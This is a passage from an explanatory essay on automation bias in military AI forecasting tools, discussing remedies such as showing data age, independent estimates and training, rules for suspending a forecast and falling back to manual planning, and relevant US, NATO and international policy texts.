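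Some questions remain uncertain however good the software is. Probasco and colleagues compare forecasting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. They recommend extra scrutiny for any forecast that is not based on well-understood physical laws. An estimate of how far the reserve can drive in an hour deserves more trust than an estimate of where its commander wants to go.

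### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Data age and uncertainty.** The arrow at the river could be labeled "last seen 00:52, one drone", and the map could shade every road that no sensor has covered in the past 20 minutes. The shading would address the gaps that went unnoticed in MDC2. None of the experiments above tested such a display, but the West Point results indirectly offer it some support. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. In the comparable public sample, the description made almost no difference. Reliability information may therefore work only for people who have learned to use it.

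*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. At the river, the intelligence officer could write down odds for the three futures before opening the software's forecast. If the officer gives a southern attack 20 percent and the software gives it 71 percent, they have probably used different evidence, and the staff can find out which report explains the gap. This takes a few minutes, so it suits decision points better than routine updates. People may also anchor on an answer they have written down and defend it.

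Explanations can make overtrust worse. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which explanations increased overreliance in some settings and reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. An officer can check "Southern attack likely: fuel trucks at this junction, 00:55" in seconds if it comes with a link to the film. Three fluent paragraphs about the enemy's doctrine may be just as persuasive, but the officer can't test them quickly.

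In the Israeli experiments, more information made participants as willing to approve the AI's strikes as a human officer's. According to the abstract, it also led to more thoughtful evaluations. Higher approval is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, so a test of explanations should include wrong recommendations and count how many people catch them.

Kahn and colleagues' results suggest that education can reduce automation bias, although their design cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. The Patriot crews trusted their automatic system too readily because the Army had not prepared them to supervise it. An exercise could include forecasts that the organizers know to be wrong, so that officers practice spotting a stale track or a possible outcome the forecast left out. It should also include surprising forecasts that are right. Otherwise officers will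 learn that rejecting a surprising forecast is the safe response, which can lead to errors like the Vincennes shooting down an airliner.

A second opinion helps little if it is based on the same display. Two officers looking at the same false track can easily agree and reinforce the mistake, as happened in the MDC2 episodes. The brigade could instead ask a scout to check the southern road, or have one analyst work from the raw reports without seeing the forecast.

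CSET concludes that efforts like these can succeed but that mishaps remain possible. A commander with ten minutes left also does not have time to write down independent odds, view all the footage and wait for a scout's report, so the staff should decide in advance which check matters most for each decision.

### When to fall back, and who decides

A rule for returning to manual methods is easier to follow if the staff writes it before the battle. The brigade might suspend the forecast when no sensor has detected the enemy reserve for 30 minutes, the drift alarm sounds twice, or the software restarts with an unknown clock error. Officers would then work from the latest confirmed reports on a separate map.

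Manual planning takes longer, so the rule has to trigger early. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, crews took about 19 minutes to build a course of action by hand. If the brigade's staff were equally fast, it would have to switch by 01:21 to have a branch ready at 01:40. A rule that triggered at 01:35 would leave the commander with neither a reliable forecast nor a plan. The staff also has to practice the manual method regularly, because people who last used it a year ago will be slow and unreliable at night.

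Some systems have no workable manual mode. A Patriot crew cannot calculate a ballistic missile intercept by hand, so suspending the system would leave the people it protects exposed. The remaining choice is how tightly to limit what such a system may do automatically.

Existing policy requires human judgment but leaves much of this to commanders. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Kahn and colleagues still cited as US policy in May 2026, calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the directive is about weapons, it largely doesn't cover a forecasting tool that only advises a commander. NATO's 2021 principles include governability, meaning people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

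Two international texts name automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. It says states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A provisional text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible.

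These texts do not specify who may suspend a forecast during an operation, so a unit's own orders have to. One reasonable arrangement would let any watch officer suspend the forecast but require the commander, or a named deputy, to approve its return. A junior officer who notices that the drone's clock is wrong could then act at once, without first persuading a busy commander.

The suspension also has to reach everyone who uses the forecast. If the brigade stops trusting its track of the reserve but the artillery's software keeps using it, the guns may still fire at the old position. The order should mark the track as suspended in every connected system, and each unit should confirm that it has seen the change. The Patriot director's order to get ready went wrong because the batteries' software did not handle it as the sender intended. Units therefore need to agree whether "suspend the forecast"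 only removes the arrow from the map or also cancels the plans and fire missions that depend on it.
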